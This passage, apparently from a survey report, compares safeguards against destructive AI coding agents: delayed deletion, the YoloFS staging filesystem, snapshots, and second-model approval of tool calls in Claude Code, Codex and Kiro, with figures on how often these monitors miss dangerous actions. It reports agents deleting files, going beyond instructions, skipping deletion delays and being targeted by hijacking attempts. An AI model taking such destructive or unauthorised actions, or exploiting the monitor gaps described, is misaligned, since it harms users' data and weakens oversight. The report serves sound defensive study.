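The delay also has to apply to every deletion route, which Railway's originally didn't, and an agent can skip the wait if it is able to empty the trash. Finally, delayed deletion uses storage. Moving files to a trash folder on the same disk frees no space, so an agent that has to free space might respond by deleting more.

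### Staging and automatic snapshots

Staging keeps all of an agent's changes separate from the real files until a person accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that does this. When an agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately. The agent can't commit its own changes. At the end, the user sees a list of everything added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes or discards them.

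YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if the result looks wrong. It was tested with 11 commands that looked ordinary but destroyed files, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran ten of them and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three it accepted the changes, but nobody had committed them, so the original files were safe.

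The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to notice. An agent might overlook the same deletion among thousands of legitimate changes. In one of the three accepted cases, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code took this to be a normal part of deployment, and a user who read the final list quickly might agree.

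Staging can also reduce the number of prompts, because changes inside the project no longer need approval in advance. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about as many tasks either way. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, because it ran commands in a restricted area and asked only when one needed to leave it. A program answered every prompt with "allow", so the experiment didn't test how well people handle prompts.

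Many programmers already rely on Git for snapshots, but Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and the agent can delete the folder that holds the history. In 42% of the reports of actual or demonstrated harm, the damage reached beyond the project. A snapshot of an entire disk covers more, but restoring it can erase work other people have done since, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. Discarding a session in YoloFS avoids this because the session holds only the agent's changes.

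Neither staging nor snapshots can undo a disclosure. YoloFS therefore asks before a command reads from a sensitive location, such as the user's home directory, unless the user has already set a rule for it. YoloFS can't hold back effects on other systems. The web request that deleted PocketOS's volume changed no local files, so the user would have found nothing to reject in the final list of changes.

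### Approval by another model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow a tool call. File reads, edits to project files and commands that match the user's narrower permission rules skip this check. For other calls, the second model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output so that neither the agent nor text from a malicious web page can persuade it to approve a call.

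The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push.

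If an agent made 10,000 calls, ten of them dangerous, the check would at these rates stop about eight of the ten and also block 40 harmless calls. Most of its blocks would be false alarms, but they would rarely interrupt anyone, because the agent usually finds another way to continue. A person who saw the same ten dangerous calls and caught them at the same rate as the testers would stop one or two.

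Anthropic compared the check with its testers. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and missed six that the testers caught. Its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. In another evaluation, all 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. The average success rate was only 0.09% even without permission checks, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks.

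*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's Codex. A separate agent reviews only the actions that would reach outside Codex's sandbox. OpenAI's documentation stresses that this changes who reviews an action and grants no new permissions. After a denial, Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. If the reviewer approves an action by mistake, the sandbox can't contain the damage, because the action reaches outside it.

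Kiro's version sends uncertain cases to the user. In a week of use inside Amazon, the model reviewed about 30% of actions and passed about 2% of those to a person, or roughly six in every 1,000 actions. This reduced interruptions, but Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions the model approved, so we can't tell from these figures whether it was safe.

Claude Code's check doesn't receive tool output, so the fact that a volume contains its own backups would normally reach it only if the user mentioned it. Anthropic has since closed one gap of this kind by including a project's current Git status in the check's input before any command that could discard uncommitted work. A hosting company could do the same for backups by reporting the date and location of the latest copy.

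Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though testers in its experiment caught few of the dangerous commands. Those testers were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. Someone who sees one request a week, with a list of what it would destroy and the date of the last tested backup, may do much better. But fewer prompts alone may not be enough, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.
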